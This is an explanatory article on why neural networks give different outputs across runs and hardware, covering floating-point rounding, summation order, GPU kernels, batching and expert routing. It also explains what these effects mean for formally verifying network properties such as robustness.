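# Verifying neural networks whose execution is not deterministic

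## Why can the same network and input give different results?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically, rather than by sampling test cases, that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in some set. Most verification methods treat the network as an exact function of real numbers, with one output for each input. Computers only approximate that function. They round the result of almost every operation, and the order in which they perform the operations depends on the processor, the software and sometimes what else the machine is doing. The same network and input can therefore give different outputs. These usually agree to many digits, but a small difference can change a close decision. An *execution* is one complete run of a network on an input, with the order of operations, the rounding and any random draws all fixed. A proof about the exact function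 does not automatically cover any of these executions.

### A network as layers of sums

A neural network takes a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. A layer consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, the *weights*, adds up the products to form a *dot product*, and adds one more fixed number, the *bias*. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves the others alone. For a neuron with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

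$$z = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b, \qquad \mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Similarly, the last layer of a language model produces one score, or *logit*, for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.

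*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) presents a network as a graph in which each node computes its value from the nodes that feed it. The graph leaves open the order in which a program visits nodes that do not depend on one another, but this order does not change their values. A program also has to choose the order in which it adds the products inside a node, and for real numbers this order does not change the sum. The *real-arithmetic network* is the function that the weights define when no operation rounds, and it has a single value for each input.

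### Floating-point numbers

Computers store most fractional numbers in *floating-point* form, which is scientific notation in base 2 with a limited number of digits. A sign bit comes first, then an exponent that sets the scale, then a *significand* that holds the digits. NVIDIA gives the example of −192, which is $-1.5 \times 2^7$, in a white paper on the arithmetic of its graphics processors (GPUs). The significand of an ordinary nonzero number always begins with a 1, so the format doesn't store that bit and has room for one more digit.

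The float32 format has 8 bits for the exponent and 23 stored bits for the significand, which gives 24 significant bits. The float64 format has 11 and 52, which gives 53 significant bits. Large language models often run in 16-bit formats, of which float16 and bfloat16 are common. bfloat16 uses more of its bits for the exponent than float16 does, so it covers a wider range of magnitudes with fewer significant digits.

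Because the number of significant bits is fixed, the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers grows with their size. In float32 the gap is 1 between $2^{23}$ and $2^{24}$, and 2 between $2^{24}$ and $2^{25}$. When the exact result of an operation falls inside a gap, the processor has to round. The usual rule, *rounding to nearest*, picks the closer neighbour or, in a tie, the one whose last significand bit is 0. A single float32 operation then has a relative error of at most $2^{-24}$, about 0.00000006, as long as the result is neither too large nor too small for the format. This bound is called the *unit roundoff*, $u$.

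Nearly all processors follow the IEEE 754 standard, which guarantees that, for a given format and rounding rule, adding the same two numbers gives the same result on every compliant machine. When a processor adds three or more numbers, however, the result can depend on the order in which it adds them.

Take 1, 1 and $2^{24}$ (which is 16,777,216) in float32. Add the ones first. Then $1 + 1 = 2$ and $2 + 2^{24} = 2^{24} + 2$, and neither step needs rounding. Now start from $2^{24}$ and add the ones singly. The exact value of $2^{24} + 1$ lies halfway between two neighbours, $2^{24}$ and $2^{24} + 2$, and the tie goes to $2^{24}$. Adding the other 1 leads to the same tie, so the total stays at $2^{24}$:

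$$(1 + 1) + 2^{24} \;\to\; 2^{24} + 2, \qquad (2^{24} + 1) + 1 \;\to\; 2^{24}.$$

Both calculations follow the standard at every step. Floating-point addition is commutative, so $a + b$ equals $b + a$, but it is not associative, so moving the brackets can change the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) base one of the central proofs in *No Soundness in the Real World* on these three numbers. In float64 both orders give $2^{24} + 2$ because the format has enough precision to represent these sums exactly, and the same effect starts only at $2^{53}$.

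A discrepancy of 2 in a total of about sixteen million becomes significant if the next step subtracts the large number. A neuron that adds a bias of $-2^{24}$ to the totals above ends up with 2 in one case and 0 in the other, so the layers that follow receive a signal from it only in the first case.

Numbers of similar size also show the effect, though more mildly. NVIDIA gives an example with three float32 numbers just above 2, 1 and 8. The two ways of bracketing the sum give results near 11 that differ by $2^{-20}$, or about one millionth. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a small experiment with eight numbers whose true sum is zero: $10^{-10}$, $10^{-5}$, $10^{-2}$, 1 and their negatives. A program shuffled them randomly 10,000 times, added them from left to right each time, and got 102 different answers, all within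 $10^{-16}$ of zero.

### Summation orders as trees

A *reduction* is an operation that combines many numbers into one. The most common reduction in a neural network is the sum inside a dot product. Processors add two numbers at a time, so any method of summing a list repeatedly chooses two entries and replaces them with their rounded sum until one entry remains. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) uses this procedure as its formal definition of a reduction order, with left-to-right addition as a special case.

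A sum can be drawn as a tree in which the numbers are the leaves and each addition is a node that joins two branches. In the tree that gives $2^{24} + 2$, one node adds the two ones, and the root adds their sum to $2^{24}$. In the tree that gives $2^{24}$, one node adds a 1 to $2^{24}$, and the root adds the other 1. The *summation order* is the whole tree. The sequence of the numbers alone does not determine the result, because it leaves out the brackets.

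For a dot product of four terms, with products $p_1$ to $p_4$, NVIDIA contrasts a serial loop with a divide-and-conquer method:

$$((p_1 + p_2) + p_3) + p_4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (p_1 + p_2) + (p_3 + p_4).$$

The loop makes a tall, lopsided tree. The divide-and-conquer tree is low and balanced, and its two halves can run at the same time on different parts of a chip. According to *Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation* (2022), the serial tree for $n$ numbers has height $n - 1$ and the balanced one has height $\log_2 n$, rounded up. For 1,024 numbers, the heights are 1,023 and 10. A leaf at the bottom of a tree goes through a rounding at every level above it, so a lower tree often means a smaller error. Speed and accuracy are both reasons to use balanced trees on parallel hardware, but neither requires everyone to use the same one.

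The number of possible trees grows very quickly with the number of terms. A tree over $n$ numbers has $2n - 1$ nodes, including the leaves, and a new number can join just above any of them, so adding one multiplies the number of trees by $2n - 1$. This gives $1 \times 3 = 3$ trees for three numbers, $1 \times 3 \times 5 = 15$ for four and 34,459,425 for ten, and dot products in real networks have hundreds or thousands of terms. Many of these trees give equal totals for any given data, but there is no simple way to tell in advance which do.

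A programmer usually can't read the tree off the program either, because a call to a library's sum function is one line of code and the tree depends on the library's implementation. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) had to reconstruct by hand the tree used by NumPy, a widely used numerical library for Python, for one version of the library on one Apple laptop chip, and then check that the reconstruction matched the library's output bit for bit. The reconstructed tree was a hierarchy with four scales.

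### Where several executions come from

One reason a network can execute differently on the same input is that the order of summation can vary. This happens when parallel threads add to a sum in whatever order they finish, or when software splits a long sum into different pieces from run to run.

Results can also vary with the hardware and the *kernel*, the routine that performs one operation, such as a matrix product, on a particular processor. Libraries contain many kernels for the same operation, and two of them can disagree even when their summation trees have the same shape. One reason is that many processors offer a fused multiply-add, which computes $x \times y + z$ and rounds once at the end, while separate instructions round the product and then the sum. NVIDIA gives a float32 example, $a \times a + b$ with $a = 1 + 2^{-23}$ and $b = -(1 + 2^{-22})$. The fused instruction returns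 the exact answer, $2^{-46}$, but the separate instructions return 0 because rounding the product discards its $2^{-46}$ term. Implementations of functions such as the exponential and the cosine also often differ in the last digits, because the standard does not require correct rounding for them and most libraries allow a small documented error.

Language models add a third source, random sampling. The program converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token at random, so the same question can get different answers by design. *Greedy decoding* always takes the token with the highest logit, which removes the random sampling but not the effects of rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that greedy decoding still gave different results across types of GPU, numbers of GPUs and batch sizes (a *batch* is the set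 of inputs that a server processes together).

Variation between runs on one machine and variation between machines are separate problems, and evidence about one does not settle the other. Thinking Machines multiplied the same pair of large bfloat16 matrices a thousand times on one GPU and got identical bits every time. In the same post, it warns that another GPU or software version may return a different value, though that value will also be the same on every run. A shared server may give identical results whenever it runs the same batch, but users do not choose the other requests in their batch, so their output can seem to change at random.

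The *deployment environment* is the combination of hardware, software, number format and settings, and it determines which executions are possible. Some environments allow exactly one execution per input. Even then, the output generally differs from that of the same network computed in real arithmetic, because rounding happens in every environment.

### Proving a property for a region of inputs

Verification starts from a property that someone wants the network to have. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the usual form as a condition $P$ on the input and a condition $Q$ on the output. The task is to decide whether

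$$\text{for all } x:\quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)),$$

where $f$ is the network. The field's oldest benchmark concerns a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. One of its properties requires that, if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". Here $P$ describes a range of distances, angles and speeds, and $Q$ rules out one of the five possible outputs.

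The example that dominates the literature is the *robustness* of a classifier. Fix an input $x^*$, say a photograph that the network classifies correctly, and a small number $\varepsilon$. The network is robust at $x^*$ if it predicts the same class for every input whose coordinates all lie within $\varepsilon$ of those of $x^*$. (Other measures of distance are possible.) It is convenient to restate this with *margins*. If $y$ is the class predicted at $x^*$, the margin over a competing class $i$ is the difference of their scores:

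$$m_i(x) = f_y(x) - f_i(x).$$

Robustness then means that no margin falls below zero anywhere in the region. A rounding error can affect robustness only if it is large enough to push a margin across zero, so much of what follows depends on how large the margins are.

Testing cannot establish such a property. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could take only three values, the region would contain about $10^{374}$ images. A directed search for bad inputs works better than random sampling, but it can also miss them. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight for which a standard attack, with 200 search steps and ten random restarts, found no misclassification. An exhaustive search then found a change within the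 same size limit that made the network classify the eight as a two.

A verifier is a program that takes the network and the property and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is *sound* if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and *complete* if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete, but neither program is useful. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound "true" gives false assurance, whereas an unhelpful "unknown" only wastes effort.

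Verifiers that aim to be both sound and complete typically reason about combinations of two cases for each ReLU: it either outputs zero or leaves its input unchanged. In the worst case, the number of combinations doubles with each additional neuron. Sound but incomplete methods avoid this growth by computing with ranges that may be too wide.

### Interval arithmetic and bound propagation

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a pair of bounds. If one quantity lies in $[l_1, u_1]$ and another in $[l_2, u_2]$, their sum lies in $[l_1 + l_2,\ u_1 + u_2]$. Multiplying by a positive constant multiplies both bounds, and multiplying by a negative constant also swaps them. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both bounds gives the bounds on its output.

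The verifier's own arithmetic also rounds, which could push a bound to the wrong side of the true value. To prevent this, the verifier uses *outward rounding*, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Take the running example in float32 with the ones added last. Float32 cannot represent $2^{24} + 1$, so the first addition gives the interval $[2^{24},\ 2^{24} + 2]$. In the second addition, the lower end rounds down to $2^{24}$ again, and the upper end, exactly $2^{24} + 3$, rounds up to $2^{24} + 4$. The final interval, $[2^{24},\ 2^{24} + 4]$, is wider than ideal but contains the exact sum.

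*Bound propagation* carries such ranges through a network layer by layer, from the input region to the scores. Consider a toy classifier with two inputs and a single ReLU neuron $h$:

$$z = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.5, \qquad h = \mathrm{relu}(z).$$

It has two classes, $A$ with score $2h + 1$ and $B$ with score $h$. At the input $(1,\ 0.5)$ it predicts $A$. Suppose each coordinate may move by $0.3$ in either direction.

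| Quantity | At the given input | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| $z$ | 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| $h$ | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Score of $A$ | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Score of $B$ | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

The lower bound on $z$ uses the smallest $x_1$ and the largest $x_2$, because the weight of $x_2$ is negative. This gives $2 \times 0.7 - 3 \times 0.8 + 0.5 = -0.5$. The upper bound uses the largest $x_1$ and the smallest $x_2$. The ReLU then replaces the negative lower bound with zero.

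Gowal and colleagues do the same calculation with the midpoint $\mu$ and half-width $r$ of each range. For a layer with weight matrix $W$ and bias vector $b$, the new midpoint is $W\mu + b$ and the new half-width is $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. In the example, $z$ has midpoint 1 and half-width $2 \times 0.3 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.5$, which agrees with the table. The method needs two matrix products per layer, so bounding the outputs for a region takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

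The table does not yet prove anything about robustness. In the worst case it allows, $A$ scores 1 and $B$ scores 2.5, a margin of $-1.5$, so the verifier has to return "unknown". That combination cannot occur, because $A$ scores 1 only when $h$ is 0 and $B$ scores 2.5 only when $h$ is 2.5. The intervals leave out the fact that both scores depend on the same neuron. Bounding the margin directly solves the problem here. The margin equals $(2h + 1) - h = h + 1$, which is at least 1, so the verifier can return "true". Gowal and colleagues do the same for the last layer of their networks.

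In deeper networks the lost connections between values accumulate, and more elaborate methods keep track of some of them. Albarghouthi illustrates the problem with a network that adds $x$ to $-x$. For $x$ between 0 and 1, intervals give an output range of $[-1, 1]$, although the output is always 0. *Zonotopes* write each value as a midpoint plus multiples of shared unknowns that range from −1 to 1. With one such unknown, $e$, $x$ becomes $0.5 + 0.5e$, its negative becomes $-0.5 - 0.5e$, and the sum is zero. Methods based on *polyhedra* instead bound each neuron's value from above with one linear formula and from below with another.

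All these methods were designed for the network in real arithmetic, and outward rounding protects the verifier's bounds on that network from the verifier's own errors. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verification assumes real numbers, while people train networks with floating-point numbers, and they want verifiers to work on the actual programs. The bound of 1 on the toy classifier's margin holds for the exact formulas, but a float32 program that evaluates the same weights computes a slightly different function, which depends partly on the order in which the program adds the terms of each sum.

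## What varies in deployed systems, and how far do outputs move?

A program that runs a neural network spends most of its time computing matrix products, whose entries are dot products. GPUs compute many of these at once. The NVIDIA H100 cards used in *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), for example, have 114 processor cores each. To keep the cores busy, the software divides the dot products among them and sometimes splits a single long dot product across several cores. This division determines the order in which the terms are added, and it depends on the chip, the software library and how much other work the machine has at that moment.

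### Additions that finish in varying order

Several cores can add to a shared total by *atomic addition*, an instruction that reads, adds and writes back in one indivisible step so that no contribution is lost. In an example from Thinking Machines, 100 cores each hold one entry of a 100-entry list. The hardware guarantees that every entry is added, but the order depends on when each core finishes. If three cores hold the earlier values 1, 1 and $2^{24}$, the total is $2^{24} + 2$ only when the core holding $2^{24}$ finishes last, so two runs on the same chip can give different totals.

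Language models rarely depend on such races when they generate text. A server usually has many separate sums to compute, so each core can compute whole sums by itself. If a sum must be split across cores, each core can add up its own piece, and a final step can add the partial sums in a fixed order. According to Thinking Machines, avoiding atomic additions slows most operations very little, and a typical *forward pass* of a language model (the computation from the input to the logits) contains none. Gond and colleagues agree. Training is different, because common implementations of attention use atomic additions to compute gradients. Networks that process graphs are also different, because they often need *scatter-add*, an operation that adds values at positions given by the data and runs much more slowly without atomic additions.

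### Split-K matrix products

A *split-K* kernel divides each dot product in a matrix multiplication into pieces for different cores, where K is the conventional name for the dot product's length. Suppose the result is 1,024 by 1,024. Efficient kernels give each core a tile of the result, say 128 by 128 entries. That makes only 64 tiles, so on an H100 with 114 cores, 50 would be idle. Splitting every dot product in half makes 128 pieces of work, enough to keep all the cores busy.

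The split also changes the summation tree. Take a dot product whose four terms are $2^{24}$, 1, 1 and 1. One core that adds them from left to right gets a different total from two cores that take two terms each:

$$((2^{24} + 1) + 1) + 1 \;\to\; 2^{24}, \qquad (2^{24} + 1) + (1 + 1) \;\to\; 2^{24} + 2.$$

Published accounts differ on whether split-K kernels repeat their results, apparently because they describe different kernels. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) write in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* that the order of the partial sums depends on thread scheduling. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) likewise describe the classic version as a race between atomic additions in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. Thinking Machines discusses kernels that combine the pieces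 in a fixed order, which repeat exactly as long as the number of pieces stays the same. A related method, *stream-K*, balances the load by cutting the dot products of different tiles in different places, so the result for one request can depend even on its position in the batch.

### Kernels that change with the batch

A server generating text for several users processes the newest token of every request together. The matrix it multiplies by the weights has one row per token, so a busier server has more rows. Libraries choose a kernel by the shape of the matrices. With few rows, a split-K kernel may be fastest. The fastest kernels for larger batches tend to use *tensor cores*, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one instruction, but at a batch size of one they usually don't. Tensor core instructions for blocks of different sizes can add in different orders internally.

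In exact arithmetic, each row of a matrix product is independent of the others. Thinking Machines multiplied a matrix of 2,048 rows by a square matrix on a GPU, then multiplied the first row alone by the same square matrix. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The chosen numbers exaggerate the effect, because the products reach a million in size and mostly cancel. Each calculation gives identical bits every time it runs.

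Normalisation layers behave similarly. They rescale each token's values using the sum of their squares. When there are many tokens, a kernel can give each one to a single core, but when there are few, it may split each sum across several cores.

A kernel is *batch-invariant* if its result for one input does not depend on the batch size. It is *position-invariant* if, for a given batch size, the result does not depend on the input's position in the batch. Gond and colleagues classify the common operations as follows.

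| Operation | Batch-invariant | Position-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix product in NVIDIA's cuBLAS library | No | Yes |
| Normalisation (RMSNorm) | No | Yes |
| Attention (FlashAttention-3) without splitting | Yes | Yes |
| Sum across GPUs, ring method | No | No |
| Sum across GPUs, tree method with fixed settings | Yes | Yes |

Developers can also leave the choice of kernel to an *autotuner*, a program that times several versions on the machine and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search for nine matrix shapes on NVIDIA A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. The search picked the same version on all three GPUs for only three of the nine shapes. When they repeated the search on one GPU, it picked a different version for one shape, because two versions were almost equally fast and timing noise determined which one measured faster. A restart that triggers a new search can therefore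 change the summation order on an otherwise unchanged machine.

### Attention, chunks and caches

An attention layer lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The layer computes a *key* and a *value* for every token, compares the current token with all the keys to get a set of weights, and adds up the values using those weights. The sum gains terms as the text grows. Servers store the keys and values in a *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

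Attention kernels process the sequence in blocks, and the block boundaries can depend on what is already in the cache. In an example from Thinking Machines, each block holds up to 32 tokens, so a server that processes 128 tokens at once needs four blocks. If 80 of the tokens are already in the cache and the kernel handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the rest. It then sums the same 128 contributions in five blocks instead of four. This is common because servers cut long prompts into chunks and reuse cached beginnings that several requests share. The same request can therefore be executed in more than one way even when it runs alone.

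The number of pieces can also depend on the load. During generation, each request has only one new token, so a kernel divides work among the cores mainly by splitting the sequence. A kernel using four pieces splits a 1,000-token sequence into runs of 250. FlashInfer, a widely used attention library, uses the largest pieces that still occupy every core, so their size changes with the number of other requests.

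### Sums across several GPUs

Large models often run on several GPUs. *Tensor parallelism* divides each weight matrix among them, and Zhang and colleagues explain why this affects some layers and not others. If the software cuts a weight matrix by columns, every GPU computes complete dot products for its share of the outputs, and the order of summation stays the same. If it cuts the matrix by rows, every GPU holds only a piece of each dot product. With $C$ GPUs,

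$$XW = \sum_{i=1}^{C} X_i W_i,$$

where GPU number $i$ computes $X_iW_i$ from its slice of the input $X$ and the weights $W$. The GPUs then exchange and add their partial results, an operation known as *all-reduce*. Language models usually alternate the two kinds of cut, so a change from two GPUs to four changes the summation tree in every attention and feed-forward block, even if each GPU's kernels repeat exactly.

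Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, on the 30 competition problems of AIME'24. They used one, two, four and eight GPUs with batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32, for a total of 12 configurations. They sampled tokens at random with a fixed seed rather than decoding greedily. With ordinary kernels in bfloat16, each problem produced 12 different texts. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.87. With these kernels, outputs on one GPU still differed from those on two, but batch size no longer affected the output in either case. It still did on four or eight GPUs. The ring method in the table above may explain why batch size mattered only with more than two GPUs. Two GPUs produce only two partial sums, and $a + b$ equals $b + a$. With more than two, the order of the additions matters, and in the ring method that order depends on where a token sits in the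 batch.

### Chips, libraries and compilers

Cooper and colleagues report that the tensor cores in NVIDIA GPUs cut off digits rather than rounding to nearest, and that the width of their internal sums changes between GPU generations. NVIDIA does not document these details, so researchers have had to infer them from tests. Unless someone switches TF32 off, matrix products in a float32 program often run on tensor cores in that format, which rounds the inputs to a 10-bit significand.

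Cooper and colleagues ran seven float32 matrix products in cuBLAS on the A100, L40S and H100, with identical inputs on each chip. The A100 and L40S gave different bits on all seven products, the L40S and H100 on five, and the A100 and H100 on four. In each mismatch, 88–99% of the entries differed, by at most about five millionths of the scale of the output. Two chips gave the same bits only when cuBLAS picked the same kernel for both, which its specification does not require.

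Compilers also introduce differences. A compiler may merge a multiplication and the addition that follows it into a fused multiply-add, or leave them separate. It may also fuse two larger steps into one kernel, which can keep the intermediate result in float32, whereas separate kernels may round it to 16 bits when the first one writes it to memory. Thinking Machines notes that on ordinary processors, some kernels handle most of an array with vector instructions and the rest with scalar ones, which don't always give identical bits. The value of a function such as the exponential can then depend on its input's position in the array.

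### Expert routing

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain many alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a small *router* sends each token to a few of them. When two experts score almost equally, a rounding difference can change which one the router selects, and the token then passes through a different expert's weights. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues consider numerical mismatches much more severe in these models.

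Some routers also make a token's treatment depend on the rest of the batch by design. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) describes a standard scheme in which each expert has a buffer of limited size. The router goes through the batch in order and assigns each token to its highest-scoring expert if that expert still has room. If an expert has room for two tokens and tokens from other requests have filled it, a third token cannot go there. The paper also proposes sorting tokens by their router scores, which protects the most important ones, but whether a token gets its expert still depends on the other images in the batch.

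*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) shows that an attacker can exploit this competition to change the model's output for someone else's input, by submitting inputs that fill up particular experts. The last input in the batch is the most exposed. A random search for attacks no longer caused an error when the target was always placed first, although an input in that position can still be affected if each token goes to more than one expert. Routers can also be designed to depend on the batch for speed. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) proposes one that tries to use as few experts as possible for the whole batch. Each token always gets its top few experts, but its other experts can depend on the rest of the batch.

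Limited buffers and batch-aware routers would make outputs depend on the batch even in exact arithmetic, so a bound on rounding errors cannot cover this effect. The network is then a function of the whole batch, and a property of one input has to hold for every batch that the input could join.

### Threads or server load?

The usual explanation for varying answers is concurrency. GPUs run thousands of threads at once, and the threads finish in an unpredictable order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), also published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives this explanation and describes a reduction as a sum in an order "determined by thread scheduling". In the Thinking Machines post, Horace He quotes a passage from the same discussion and argues that it misses the main cause.

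He first observes that the kernels in a forward pass give identical results when rerun on the same input, as the matrix product in his test did a thousand times. A server that receives the same requests and processes them in the same way therefore returns the same bits, however many threads it runs. But the load on the server varies, and this changes the batch size and therefore the summation order. He adds that servers built on CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem.

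He tested the explanation on Qwen3-235B, a large mixture-of-experts model, with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The server generated 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each by greedy decoding. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The GPU still ran its threads in parallel, so the variation should have remained if thread timing had caused it. The result also suggests that the model's router did not make requests compete on this server. The test used only one prompt on one system, but replacing the kernels isolates the cause well.

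Later work mostly supports He. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the developers of a popular language-model server, accepts that varying batch sizes are the largest source of variation. Cooper and colleagues found that the first row of a float32 matrix product changed at every batch size they tried above one on the A100 and H100. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one prompt on Qwen3-8B, running it alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed prompts. Only the batch of 8 gave a different text from the prompt run alone, starting at token 58. A larger batch therefore doesn't necessarily change the output more, which makes sense if the change depends on which kernel the library picks.

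*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) still attributes the variation to concurrent processes. But the experiment changed the other prompts in the batch, so it cannot separate the effects of thread timing from those of batch shape.

He's explanation covers repeated requests to one server, but not changes in the type or number of GPUs. Zhang and colleagues found that much of the variation from those changes remained even with batch-invariant kernels. The concurrency explanation still holds for kernels that use atomic additions. A verifier has to distinguish these cases because atomic additions can happen in any order in which the cores might finish, whereas a repeatable kernel uses one summation tree for each batch shape and each way of splitting the request.

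### From a last-bit difference to a different text

Under greedy decoding, a small numerical difference can change which token is chosen. Yuan and colleagues show two runs that produced the same text up to a certain point. In one run, the most likely next token was "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the other, it was "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know". The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, so the logit for "know" was about 0.125 higher than the logit for "have" in the first run and very slightly lower in the second. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits are in that range and stored in bfloat16, one step of rounding is enough to remove a difference of 0.125.

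Cooper and colleagues use two quantities to predict when this happens. The first is the lead $g(t)$ of the best token over the runner-up at position $t$, which is the margin of the predicted token over its closest competitor. The second, $\Delta(t)$, is the change in that lead between GPUs $A$ and $B$:

$$g(t) = \ell_1(t) - \ell_2(t), \qquad \Delta(t) = g_A(t) - g_B(t).$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the two highest logits. The GPUs choose different tokens only if the change is larger than the lead and goes against the leading token.

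The most likely token's lead over the next is usually far too large for rounding to matter. Across 2.6 million generated tokens, the median lead ranged from 4 to 19 depending on the model, and a lead of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as likely as the next. But about 1% of the leads were below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 was below 0.001. Changing the GPU shifted the lead by a median of 0.063 in bfloat16 and between 0.00002 and 0.00004 in float32.

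For small values of $x$, the share of tokens with a lead below $x$ was close to $\rho x$, with $\rho$ between 0.06 and 0.17. If shifts and leads are independent, the probability of a flip at one token, and of at least one flip in a text of $L$ tokens, are

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[P(g < |\Delta|)\big], \qquad 1 - (1-p)^L.$$

The factor of one half is there because only shifts against the leading token can cause a flip. As a rough example, with $\rho = 0.1$, a shift of 0.063 and a text of 500 tokens, $p$ is about 0.003 and the chance of at least one flip is about 79%. With a shift of 0.00002, that chance falls to about 0.05%. In the 18 cases where Cooper and colleagues measured any divergence, the formula typically predicted about 1.5 times the observed rate, which is close for such a simple model. The formula also implies that extra precision never eliminates flips, because ten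 times less numerical noise only makes them ten times rarer.

After a flip, the model computes every later token from a different preceding text. Gond and colleagues measured the effect with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and real user prompts. They generated 512 tokens for each of 350 requests, first with each request alone in its batch and then on a server that received six requests per second. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched completely. After the first mismatch, another usually followed almost immediately. They compared tokens position by position, so a sentence shifted by one word counts as a mismatch even if its meaning is the same.

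Token probabilities can also change when the chosen token does not. Fu and colleagues ran 10 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, in batches with other questions. They repeated each configuration 50 times on three types of NVIDIA GPU and on Huawei's Ascend 910. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, the probability varied by less than 0.01% in about 90% of cases, and by as much as 5% in about 1% of cases. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, although the logits varied about equally across all probabilities. This is because the same change in logits has less effect on a probability near 0 or 1. With only two possible tokens, for example, a small change $\delta$ in the difference of their logits changes the probability $p$ of the first token by about $p(1-p)\delta$. For $\delta = 0.06$, that is 1.5 percentage points at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.06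 points at $p = 0.99$. The variation was similar for all four main models, and for versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion weights.

### How far answers move

Variation of this kind was known before large language models. Fu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, who found significant differences between runs of deep learning programs with the same code, settings and random seeds. They also cite experiments in which the same convolutional network, a type long used for images, ended up with different weights when it was trained again. Higher precision reduced those differences but did not remove them.

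In some of the most recent measurements on language models, Cooper and colleagues ran three models of three to eight billion weights on four benchmarks of mathematics and science questions, with greedy decoding and a batch size of 32. In bfloat16, the models produced different texts on at least two of the three GPU types for 31% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark, with a median of about 85%. When only the composition of the batches changed between runs on a single GPU, up to 25% of the comparisons showed a difference. In float32, the same models produced different texts across GPU types for at most 0.51% of the questions.

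The same study also found variation that came from the prompt rather than the arithmetic. Llama-3.2's prompt template inserts the current date, so runs that crossed midnight gave the model different inputs. This alone caused apparent divergence between GPUs on up to 37.6% of the prompts, until the researchers held the date constant.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect correctness and length. They tested four models under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The first two models in the table write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. All figures are for greedy decoding in bfloat16 unless marked otherwise, and the standard deviations are across the 12 configurations.

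| Model | Accuracy on AIME'24, standard deviation (points) | Accuracy on MATH500, standard deviation (points) | Answer length on MATH500, standard deviation (tokens) | MATH500 questions with differing texts | The same in float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 2,774 | 99.6% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 4,015 | 100% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 53 | 90.2% | 1.8% |
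| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 124 | 77.6% | 9.2% |

Later papers often quote the first entry as a 9% variation in accuracy. It is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations is larger. It also comes from a test of only 30 problems, where one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. For comparison, the percentage of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point, although nearly every text changed. Most changes in wording evidently did not affect whether the final answer was right, or cancelled out in the average. Output lengths were less stable. For the two reasoning models, the standard deviation on AIME'24 was over 9,000 tokens per question, with a limit of 32,768.

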